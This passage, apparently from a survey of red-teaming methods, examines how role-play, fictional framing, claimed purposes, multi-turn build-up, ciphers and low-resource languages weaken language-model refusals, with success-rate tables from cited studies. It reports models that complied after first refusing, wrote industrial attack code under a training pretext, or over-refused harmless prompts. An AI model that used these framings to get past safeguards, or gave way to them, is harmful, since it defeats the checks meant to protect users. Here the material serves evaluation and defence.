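Suppose a customer of the online bookshop wants to know the name of the murderer in a novel. They could ask the chatbot to speak as the novel's detective, ask for a short story in which two readers discuss the last chapter, or claim to be a librarian cataloguing endings. The base request is the same each time, but each frame gives the chatbot a different reason to answer it.

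A role-play prompt gives the model a character to speak as. Staying in character becomes an instruction like any other, and a polite refusal breaks it. The character also changes which reply is likely as text. A detective at the end of a novel, for example, normally names the culprit. Wei and colleagues explain the DAN prompts by both effects. The detailed rules about playing the character exploit the model's training to follow instructions, and the required label at the start of each reply exploits its training to predict text.

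A fictional framing gives the model a story to finish. Stories often include crimes, and they rarely break off because the narrator refuses to continue. The framing also makes harmful material look like a character's words, although a reader can copy a working method from a story as easily as from a manual.

A claimed purpose gives a reason the request might be legitimate, without asking the model to pretend. The reason is often true, since librarians, nurses and fraud investigators do ask awkward questions, but the model usually can't check it. Safety training that sorts requests by apparent intent, as OpenAI's did before GPT-5, is vulnerable to such claims because they change the apparent intent without changing the information requested.

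This account of stories and purposes is partly inference, because Wei and colleagues did not compare the three kinds of frame. Giarrusso and colleagues list the three separately in their taxonomy, calling a claimed purpose "benign context framing", but place them all in one family. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) had earlier grouped role-play with persuasion, as techniques that rely more on what a message means in context than on its literal content.

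There is some evidence that personas and stories work differently inside a model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a persona prompt added a component to the internal state of a small model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, that was distinct from the refusal component, while fictional framing did not. A defence that strengthened the refusal component reduced the success rate of fictional framing to 16.5%, but cut that of persona prompts by only somewhat more than half. The persona rate fell to 17.5% only when the researchers also suppressed the persona component. On another model, Mistral-7B, persona attacks still succeeded 51% of the time when both methods were used. A tester who tries only stories could therefore overlook a defence's weakness against personas.

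Even personas that are not villainous can weaken refusal. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested language models on classic psychology studies, some of them on socially sensitive subjects. Models given either of two personas refused far less often than models given none. Because the study used only two personas, it could not show whether their traits mattered or whether any assigned role would have had the same effect.

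Some personas make a model more cautious. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), casting the model as a safety monitor raised its refusal rate for attacks on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting with positive personas gave only limited protection, and proposes training a safe role into the model instead. Role-play changes the kind of reply the model produces, so its effect on safety depends on the character, and many of the available characters would not refuse.

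Real role-play prompts usually combine these elements. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four frames, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and a historical case study. They divided each into a persona, a scenario, and a closing section with the task, rules and output instructions, then tested every combination of the three parts.

On average across the four models, adding the scenario to prompts that already had the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points. Adding the instructions to prompts that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to prompts that had both raised it by another 12.4. The persona's effect might be larger in frames built around a stronger character. Still, giving the model a task mattered more here than giving it an identity, as one would expect if competing objectives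 explain the failures.

### Measurements on recent models

Complete frames greatly reduced refusals in the four models Chowdhury and colleagues tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of plain harmful requests, but only 0% to 10.4% of framed ones, averaged over the four frames. Part of the drop may be because, for three of the models, the plain requests came with a standard system message (a background instruction) that the framed prompts lacked. Also, a reply that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful.

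Maple and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks for MLCommons, an industry consortium. They put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, first plainly and then with a jailbreak technique. The models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of the plain requests. Role-play and template attacks raised this to 35.7%, the highest rate of any category. The rate was 32.8% for attacks that enclose the request in a rigid output format, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes of wording.

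The ranking is more useful than the percentages because the automatic judge was inaccurate. It passed 16.4% of the replies that humans labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they labelled safe. These error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, since a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would report at least that share of all replies as unsafe, and the overall rate under attack was 18.65%. We therefore can't use them to estimate how far the true rate for role-play is from the reported 35.7%. The judge may also make more mistakes on stories than on plain text, which would affect the ranking.

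Results for some of Anthropic's 2026 models look very different. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, including DAN-style role-play and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
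| One persuasive rewriting of the request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates had almost stopped working, but the persuasive rewritings, which used role-play along with hypothetical questions and appeals to authority, did far better. An attacking model wrote a new one for each request, so the target could not simply have learned to recognize a familiar text. Someone who tested only the fixed templates might wrongly report that Anthropic had solved the problem of role-play attacks.

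Franco gives examples of frames that suited the subjects where Fable 5.1 was weak: a researcher studying coercion, a compliance team modelling fraud, and a novelist writing a violent scene. In two of these, the user claims a purpose for the request, and the third is close to that. On requests about psychological manipulation, 45.6% of attempts against the model succeeded. This suggests that professional framing is still a weakness, but Franco did not measure each kind of frame separately.

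Some of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 might be due to a better attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model for the later tests. Fable 5 left many more prompts unanswered, but that does not explain the gap. Among prompts that got a reply, the persuasive rewritings succeeded 0.69% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.50% on Fable 5.1.

Franco also read a sample of confirmed successful attacks on Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark and then gave the harmful content. A judge that looked only at the opening lines would have marked these replies as safe.

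### Why a usage sample tests role-play poorly

Most people who ask a chatbot to play a character want entertainment, practice or help with writing. A usage sample will include many of these conversations, but very few will contain anything to refuse.

Suppose 2% of the bookshop's 10 million daily prompts involve role-play, and one role-play prompt in 10,000 is an attempt to extract an ending. That makes 20 attempts a day. A random sample of 3,000 prompts would contain about 60 role-plays but have only a 0.6% chance of including an attempt. A sample of 1.3 million, the number of conversations OpenAI analysed across four releases, would contain two or three attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, that sample has only a 23% chance of containing a failure.

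Red-team tests can't rely on plain harmful requests alone. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, the models gave unsafe replies to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime, the lowest rate for any subject. With jailbreak techniques applied, the rate was 16.67%, the largest rise for any subject. The benchmark does not break that rate down by technique, so role-play's share is unknown.

Even when a sample includes a harmful role-play, the judge has to notice the harm. A customer may ask for a detective story that ends in a confession, and the chatbot may write one whose plot happens to match a novel on sale. The judge would have to know the novel to see the failure. If a thriller scene describes a poisoning, the judge has to decide whether the details would work outside the story. When nine of Maple and colleagues' reviewers rated the same 40 replies, they agreed closely on the final verdict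 (0.88) but less on how much a reply would help someone cause harm (0.63).

Role-play is already a common use of AI models, so testers can write many role-play prompts without making them look unnatural. A short, fluent request for a scene between two characters could pass for an ordinary message whatever the tester's purpose. Role-play is therefore a weaker argument for unnatural prompts than encoded text is.

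The objection is right that the frame is common, but testers need the frame together with a harmful request, and that combination is rare. If test prompts must match ordinary use in both content and form, almost all the role-play among them will be harmless. If they must match only in form, testers can still write a harmful scene, but they may have to cut the long lists of rules and output instructions that few people would type for fun. In Chowdhury and colleagues' frames, the section containing those instructions had the largest measured effect.

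Because role-play is popular, developers also can't simply block it. Claude v1.3 came close to doing so when it refused harmless questions along with harmful ones. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona were at first more likely than ordinary models both to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. A tester can detect both errors by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one in the same frame, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, and recording both results.

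## Conversations that build up context over several turns

A role-play prompt can fit its whole frame into one message, but building up context takes several turns, each a user's message and the model's reply. A model that refuses a request at the start of a conversation may grant it a few turns later.

### Why a conversation can undo a refusal

A chat model does not answer the latest message in isolation. At each turn it receives the whole conversation so far and writes the next reply. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write this as:

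*rₜ* = *M*(*qₜ* | *Hₜ₋₁*)

A model's reply depends on the new message and on all earlier messages and replies in the conversation. A tester can therefore change the reply by changing the earlier turns, without altering the last message.

One explanation for why the model stops refusing is that it continues what it has already written. After several helpful answers on a subject, another helpful answer is the most likely next text, much as an enthusiastic opening made refusal less likely in the 2023 experiments. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested part of this explanation. The researchers took the final harmful replies from build-up attacks and measured a model's internal states for the same replies with more or fewer of the preceding turns included. With the full conversation included, the states were closer to those for harmless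 text than to those for harmful text.

The conversation history changes how a model represents the same answer. The researchers call this a possible explanation of why the attack works. They are right to be cautious, because a harmless-looking state could accompany a harmful answer without causing it. To show that the states cause the answer, researchers would need to edit them, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for role-play.

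An attacker can also spread a harmful purpose over messages that each look harmless. Suppose a customer of the online bookshop asks the chatbot about one suspect after another, and each answer rules that suspect out. The customer never asks who the murderer is, but eventually only one name remains. The chatbot can protect the ending only if it works out the customer's purpose from the sequence of messages.

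Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety and capability report released with the model, describes cybersecurity conversations in which the older Sonnet 4.6 often missed the harmful purpose, helping step by step until a step was clearly harmful. Sonnet 5 tended to ask earlier what the finished work was for. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, reports that prompts that seem benign alone can work as jailbreaks when sent in sequence. Its conversations also succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims, but a separate tool wrote the single prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns.

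The third explanation is that safety training consists mostly of short exchanges. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, suggest this as a reason why defences fail in longer conversations. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation, because the model can hold a long conversation but was trained to refuse mostly in short ones. Li and colleagues did not test the explanation, so it is still conjecture. To test it properly, researchers could train two copies of a model, giving only one of them safety examples from long conversations, and compare how they behave.

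Some later results count against any explanation that depends only on the number of turns. *M2S* (2025) reports that single prompts condensed from multi-turn jailbreaks worked about as well as the original conversations, and sometimes better. If a shortage of long safety examples were the whole cause, condensing the conversation into one message should have restored the refusals. But condensed prompts are also unusual, and safety training may have missed them too. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, about half of an attacker's messages were enough to get the same result. The attacker may still have needed the other half to discover which messages would work.

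### Scale AI's human testers

Li and colleagues carried out their study in 2024 at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests AI models. At the time, researchers mostly checked defences with automated, single-turn attacks. Scale AI instead used experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. They worked through a chat window and could not see inside the model.

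The testers attacked four defences, all applied to the same small model, Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. Each tester had 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers tried each request independently. An attack counted as a success only if the tester, a second person and finally GPT-4o all judged the reply harmful.

| Defence | Human testers | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
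|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues summarise their result as human testers succeeding more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. That summary does not fit every defence. Against RR, the human testers succeeded only 51.7% of the time. They succeeded most often against DERTA, but at least one automated attack also worked against it on 68.3% of requests. The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result. LAT is the clearest example of a defence that did well against automated attacks and badly against people.

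The dataset that Scale AI compiled from the study contains 537 successful conversations with 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 each. The success rates are for defences on a small 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail.

### Human effort and extra turns

The study did not separate the effects of human effort and extra turns. People could read each reply, change their approach and keep going for half an hour, and they knew tactics from dozens of commercial red-teaming projects. The automated attacks had one turn each, although two could use the model's internal workings.

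In the HarmBench tests, 91.62% of successful conversations had more than one turn. This figure doesn't show how many needed more than one, because testers were free to send several messages. Not every long conversation relied on a gradual build-up, either. Testers labelled each success with its main tactic, and of the 124 successes against RR, they labelled 40 as direct requests and 32 as a series of harmless-looking turns.

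Later work shows that multi-turn attacks can be effective without a human attacker. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time within five. But each extra turn is also another attempt, which could account for part of the rise.

Some recent evidence also suggests that human effort matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes outside attempts to get the model to complete a set of harmful cyber tasks. One team completed a single task in roughly 100 hours, while another completed none in about 16 hours. Two automated attackers also completed none, although one made 150 attempts at each task. One success is too little to measure the advantage of human attackers, and this was not specifically a multi-turn test. Human skill and extra turns probably both contributed to the 2024 gap, but these results don't show how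 much each contributed.

### Natural messages in an engineered conversation

A rule that every test message must look natural would allow the bookshop conversation about suspects. Customers do ask about characters in novels, so each question would pass, but hardly any customer would ask about every character. If the rule is meant to keep tests close to ordinary use, it fails here because it checks each message separately rather than the whole conversation.

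The tester could instead apply the rule to whole conversations, but that would exclude the questions about suspects, and the tester would miss the flaw they expose. This problem arises only in multi-turn attacks, because every message in a build-up may look natural, whereas an encoded request looks odd as soon as someone reads it.

A rule that judges each message separately can also reject ordinary text. A fragment such as "shorter, please" would be a strange opening message but is normal after a long answer, so a reviewer needs the preceding turns to judge it.

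Safety filters that check each message separately have the same weakness. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector must use the conversation history, because a score for one prompt cannot capture an intention that a user has split across several.

Some failures of this kind happen without an attacker. In its mental health tests for Sonnet 5, Anthropic checked whether the model's later answers took into account an early sign of distress, such as a job loss, and listed this as an area for improvement. A usage sample could reveal such a failure if it keeps conversations whole.

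### Multi-turn tests in system cards

Anthropic now runs multi-turn tests alongside single-message ones before it releases a model. For each test case, its policy experts specify a simulated user's character, goals and tactics. Another Claude model writes that user's messages, and the model under test replies. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout.

The results for Claude Opus 5 show how much the two kinds of test can differ. Anthropic tested the model through its API, the interface for developers, without any background instructions, and also with the instructions used on claude.ai, its consumer product. Neither test included the additional safeguards Anthropic runs in production.

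| Subject and setting | Harmless replies to single requests | Conversations appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, API | 100% | 86% |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 100% | 99% |
| Suicide and self-harm, API | 99.28% | 69% |
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 100% | 90% |

The single-message test measures whether a reply made harm easier, while the conversation test uses a broader set of criteria, which differs by subject. Anthropic's reviewers criticised replies for being too long for someone in distress or for speculating about a diagnosis, which are faults even when a reply gives no help with self-harm. The 69% therefore does not mean that the model gave harmful help in 31% of conversations.

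A conversation also contains more replies that can go wrong. If ten replies each had an independent 99.28% chance of passing, about 93% of conversations would pass. The actual rate of 69% is much lower, though part of the drop could come from the stricter criteria. Still, a developer who looked only at the single-message results would see almost no room for improvement.

Scores for single messages and conversations can also change differently between models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. Changes in conversation scores also vary by subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and influence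 operations.

### Automated auditors

In these suites, a person plans each simulated user in advance. An automated auditor has more freedom. It is a language model that is given a behaviour to investigate, invents a situation, talks to the model under test and adapts to its replies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios and acknowledges that the company's alignment testing still has limits.

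Researchers used an auditing tool called Petri to test seven models against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's 30,000-word description of how Claude should behave. They divided the document into 205 testable tenets, and an auditing model tried to provoke a violation of each one in conversations of up to 30 turns. A second review then checked every transcript flagged in the first scoring. The confirmed violation rate was 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6.

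Some violations happened only because the conversation continued. Sonnet 4.5 declined three questionable requests in one conversation but complied each time after the user objected. When the researchers ran a similar test based on OpenAI's published rules, GPT-5.2 recognised signs of mania in a user and refused to plan an investor pitch, but two turns later it wrote a business plan for investors. Someone testing with single messages would have recorded these first replies as successful refusals.

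Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test, according to its system card. In conversation with the auditor, however, it wrote working attack code for industrial control systems when the auditor presented the job as training.

The violation rates are rough estimates. To save money, the researchers did not repeat the tests to average out chance variation, and a different automated method found violations that Petri had missed. The second review confirmed violations in only four of the 20 Sonnet 4.6 transcripts that the first scoring had flagged. The auditor's scenarios may also differ from real use, so the rates may not apply to ordinary conversations.

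### Cost, branching and scoring

Multi-turn testing is slow, especially when people do it. Three half-hour attempts at each of 240 requests would take 360 hours for one defence. Scale AI's testers often finished sooner, and their successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

Even with simulated users, conversations take enough resources to run that samples stay small. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 9 percentage points for Opus 5's 69% score on self-harm conversations, and 0.20 points for the single-message score. If these are ordinary 95% margins, they imply samples of about 100 conversations and 7,000 single messages. With so few conversations, Sonnet 5's score of 63% is hard to distinguish from Opus 5's 69%.

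The number of possible conversations also grows quickly with each turn. A tester who considers three possible messages at each of five turns has 3⁵, or 243, conversations to choose from. Many testers also branch, going back to an earlier turn and trying a different message. This can help because a refusal otherwise stays in the conversation history. One of Scale AI's testers reported that a single failed reply from the RR model spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to branch or start again. The success rate therefore depends on whether the test allows branching.

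Zhang and colleagues measured how much such rules matter. They ran five published automated attacks with 159 harmful requests, first as the attacks' inventors had designed them, with up to 50 exchanges. They then allowed at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter standard under which three judges had to agree. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

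| Conditions | Lowest of the five | Average | Highest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 exchanges, attack's own judge | 24.1% | 53.6% | 81.1% |
| Up to 10 exchanges, attack's own judge | 15.1% | 36.6% | 65.4% |
| Up to 50 exchanges, all three judges | 12.0% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| Up to 10 exchanges, all three judges | 7.6% | 14.6% | 25.2% |

The ranking also changed. The attack that scored lowest under the original conditions came second under the strictest ones, while one that had scored 71.1% came last. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a multi-turn success rate partly measures how much searching the test allowed. Anyone reporting such a rate therefore needs to state the judge, the number of exchanges and the rules on retries.

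A judge that reads only the last reply in a conversation will miss the failure if the model gave away most of the answer earlier and then refused the final request. In the Scale AI study, GPT-4o judged each reply separately and counted a conversation as harmful if any reply was. It still rejected between 6% and 12% of the conversations that human reviewers had accepted as successful attacks, depending on the defence. Some of this disagreement could come from conversations in which the replies are harmful only when combined.

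Conversation length can also mislead an evaluator. In the attacks that *PsychoPass* (2026) analysed, every failed attempt ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. A program trained to recognise successful attacks could therefore score well just by counting turns. The attacks ran long only because they had not yet worked, but a tester might wrongly conclude that models are safer in long conversations.

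## Encoded requests and languages with little safety training

Encoding a request changes its text but keeps its meaning, whereas role-play and gradual build-ups change what surrounds the request. Rao and colleagues call encoding and similar techniques orthographic because they alter the script, spelling or encoding of the words. Translating a request into a language that is rare in the training data can have a similar effect, although anyone who speaks that language can easily understand it.

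For example, the online bookshop's sentence "The shop opens at nine" could take any of these forms:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet | Wkh vkrs rshqv dw qlqh |
| Altered spelling | Th3 sh0p 0pens at n1ne |
| Code-like structure | A short program that stores the five words separately and joins them |
| Translation into Welsh | Mae'r siop yn agor am naw |

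A capable model can often read all four. A tester wants to know whether it still refuses requests it would refuse in plain English.

### Where the failure arises

Suppose the bookshop installs a filter that blocks any message containing the word "murderer". A customer can get past it by swapping a few letters for digits. The chatbot can still read the word, because its pretraining text contained many odd spellings. It may then give away the ending if its safety training consisted mostly of plain English questions.

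The attack works if the filter misses the altered text, the model understands it, and the refusal training does not carry over from plain English. This failure to carry over is a case of mismatched generalisation. If there is no filter, the attack needs only the last two conditions.

A filter that looks for harmful meaning instead of particular words must still be able to read the message. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested specialised safety filters on prompts in ten African languages. About half of the prompts were harmful, so guessing would score around 50% on the paper's measure, which counts both missed harm and false alarms. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1% or less. Some mostly missed harmful prompts, while others mostly flagged harmless ones.

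General-purpose commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds. A small filter in front of a large chatbot may therefore be unable to read messages that the chatbot can read. Checking the chatbot's replies doesn't necessarily solve this, because a model that can read a cipher can often answer in it.

### A model must understand a request to answer it

A model that cannot decode a harmful request cannot usefully answer it. This safety is accidental, and a more capable successor may not have it.

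In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first checked whether each model could hold a conversation in a given cipher, counting a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant. They then measured how often GPT-4's answers to questions about crime were unsafe. Their prompts gave the model a role as a cipher expert and showed it a few sample answers, which were unsafe in the main test and safe in a second one.

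| Form of the English text | Valid replies, GPT-3.5 | Valid replies, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-4, unsafe samples | Unsafe, GPT-4, safe samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text that the prompt called a cipher | 100% | 96% | 70.9% | 1.0% |
| ASCII (number codes for letters) | 48% | 100% | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| Letters moved three places | 0% | 94% | 73.4% | 25.6% |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | 55.3% | 39.7% |
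| Reversed alphabet | 0% | 24% | not measured | not measured |

GPT-3.5 could not converse in Morse code, so it could not give harmful answers in it, but GPT-4 could do both. Wei and colleagues had found the same difference between the two models in their tests of encoded requests.

In the main test, plain English that claimed to be a cipher produced unsafe answers about as often as real ciphers did, so the role and the unsafe samples must have contributed a great deal to the high rates. The second test, which used safe samples, is a better measure of the ciphers' own effect. Plain text produced unsafe answers 1.0% of the time and ASCII 2.0%, compared with 25.6% for the shifted alphabet and 39.7% for Morse code. The shifted alphabet and Morse code seem to have weakened refusals by themselves, while ASCII added almost nothing.

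A model can understand a cipher and still respond safely to harmful questions written in it. Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII prompts, and none were unsafe. The researchers also invented a cipher with a random alphabet, which GPT-4 failed to follow even after more than ten examples. They concluded that models learn to read ciphers mainly from examples in their pretraining text. A stronger model might work out an invented cipher, so testers can't assume that this limit still holds.

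### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used an online translation service to translate 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. Four of the languages were low-resource, meaning that little digital text exists in them. They sent the translated requests to GPT-4, translated its replies back into English and labelled the replies by hand.

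| Language | Answered the harmful request | Refused | Unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

At least one of the four translations succeeded for 79% of the requests. The figure was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11% for four with a large amount.

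GPT-4 refused less than 5% of the Hmong requests, but most of the others got an unclear reply, in which it repeated phrases, misread the request or merely translated it. These replies lowered the attack success rate, which makes GPT-4 look safer in Hmong than in Scots Gaelic. Excluding unclear replies in both languages, it answered 86% of the Hmong requests and 49% of the Scots Gaelic ones. GPT-4 often handled Hmong too poorly to give a harmful answer, so improving its Hmong without improving its refusals would have made it more dangerous.

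Yong and colleagues also tried a standard computer encoding, Base64, which worked on only 0.2% of requests. They suggested that OpenAI might already have added protection against Base64, though any such protection did not extend to Zulu. They attributed the language gap to mismatched generalisation, but acknowledged that they had shown how the attack works and not why, because they knew little about how GPT-4 had learned these languages.

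### Separating refusal from confusion

Two later studies found the same problem with scores for African languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that three open models that had refused many English prompts refused none in Yoruba. Low measured harm in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension, so the study recommends reporting how well a model understood the prompts along with its refusal and harm rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts and resisted the attacks in all three languages tested, so a model can understand prompts well without being less safe.

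*TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests for African languages, counts harmful replies separately from "deflected" ones, which are incoherent or off the subject. Neither count followed a clear pattern across languages, but their sum was higher in languages with less training data. A low harm rate can therefore mean that the model didn't understand the prompts. The models also refused many harmless prompts, often close to half, in English as well as in the African languages, so a high refusal rate can mean over-refusal.

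A tester can avoid both mistakes by also sending harmless requests in the same language or cipher. If the bookshop's chatbot can't give the shop's opening hours in Yoruba, its failure to name a murderer in Yoruba isn't evidence about its safety training.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) and found that safety training still transferred poorly from English to languages with less data. Most of the studies attributed this to how little pretraining covered these languages. If so, more safety examples may not be enough, because a model also needs to know the language well enough to recognise a harmful request.

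For its multilingual tests, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) had five leading models act as safety filters and label text in 18 languages. It scored them from 0 to 1 on how well they identified unsafe text, not on whether they refused requests. On a benchmark of generally harmful prompts, the average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.85 and varied little between languages. On prompts that tested compliance with regional AI rules, the range was much wider, from 0.33 for Doubao 1.8 to 0.84 for GPT-5.2.

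The overall multilingual score for Grok 4.1 Fast in the comparison is doubtful. It is listed as 45.97%, the lowest of the five models and identical to Grok's score for regulatory compliance. But Grok's detailed multilingual results average about 62%, which would put it ahead of Doubao 1.8 at 51.75%.

We can't tell from these scores whether the weakness seen in 2023 persists, because the 18 languages did not include Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. A model that recognises a harmful request may also still answer it, as Chowdhury and colleagues found with role-play.

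Ma and colleagues also attacked the models with 30 known jailbreak methods, including ciphers, code-like disguises and translation. They did not publish a success rate for each method, but reported that fixed templates and surface disguises had limited success overall. Qwen3-VL and Doubao 1.8, however, remained highly vulnerable to altered text. Under one attack, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe replies 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Chinese is common in training data, so a language can have plenty of text and still have weak safety training.

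Encodings had low success rates in Maple and colleagues' benchmark, as did fixed templates in Franco's tests. These results also suggest that ready-made encodings have become much less effective.

The best recent evidence on minority languages comes from Azime and colleagues. They built prompts around situations in particular African countries, translated them by machine, and had native speakers check and correct the text. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored replies to both harmful and harmless prompts. Six of the ten models show the range:

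| Model | Safety score, English | Safety score, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 79.6 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

The gap between English and the African languages had nearly closed for GPT-5.6 Luna but was over 30 points for the small open models. The judge came from the same family as the top-scoring model, which may have raised that model's score. Many of the small models' replies were too garbled to help anyone, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance", so these models' low scores don't mean that they gave harmful answers most of the time.

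The models that wrote best in the African languages were also the safest in them. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because a model is most vulnerable when it knows a language well enough to answer but has not yet learned to refuse in it. When Azime and colleagues trained two small models on examples of appropriate replies, the models began to refuse or redirect requests properly instead of giving garbled answers. Adding explicit safety labels to the training made the results worse for one of the two models.

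Other models still refuse much less often in some languages than in English. In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four of these languages. Some of the replies that were not refusals may have been confused, so the drop does not measure how much harmful help the models gave.

### Does anyone write like this?

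An obvious objection to these tests is that nobody writes this way, and for ciphers that is nearly true. Hardly any customer will write to the bookshop in Morse code, so a tester who wants to know how often ordinary customers see a spoiled ending can leave Morse code out.

Ciphers belong in a red-team test because an attacker can produce one in seconds with a free tool. They have performed poorly in recent tests, which is a reason to spend less of the budget on familiar ones but not to drop them. Testers also have a reason to repeat old tests as models become more capable. An encoding that drew only gibberish from one model may work on its successor, so a clean result from last year may no longer hold even if nobody has invented a new attack.

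Altered spelling and code-like text are less unusual. People make typing errors, use slang and replace letters to get around word filters on social media. Programmers often paste code into chatbots. As with role-play, the form can be ordinary even though it is rarely combined with a harmful request.

The objection is wrong about minority languages. Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo each have tens of millions of native speakers, and Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages. Not all of them use chatbots, but for those who do, these are ordinary languages rather than codes. If a Yoruba prompt looks unnatural in a test set, it is because the test-maker collected mostly English prompts.

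Suppose one in every 1,000 of the bookshop's 10 million daily prompts is in Yoruba. That makes 10,000 a day, but a random sample of 3,000 prompts would contain about three. The bookshop would learn almost nothing about how its chatbot behaves in Yoruba from three good replies. If the tester tidied the sample by discarding messages in other languages, the sample would contain no Yoruba prompts.

Minority languages are therefore a good reason to widen test coverage but a poor argument for unnatural prompts. The bookshop could widen its coverage by collecting several hundred ordinary messages from Yoruba speakers. A rule that test prompts must resemble real use would require such messages if the tester applied it to all the bookshop's customers. A red team should also test whether an English speaker can get past a refusal by translating a harmful request, but that is a different case.

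Mixing languages can be an attack or an ordinary way of speaking. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites an experiment in which prompts that mixed several languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 40% of the time. But the reviewers point out that people in much of Africa routinely switch languages mid-conversation. A tester who excluded mixed-language prompts as artificial would leave out prompts written the way many people there talk.

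Translating an English test set doesn't give full coverage either, because some harms are local. In one case the review describes, a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. An English test set probably wouldn't mention those products, so its Hausa translation would miss the failure.

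## Prompts aimed at weaknesses already known

A tester can use role-play, a gradual build-up or an encoding to aim at a known weakness. Such prompts are a separate kind because the tester takes them from a record of inputs that have already made some model fail.

### Why testers start from recorded failures

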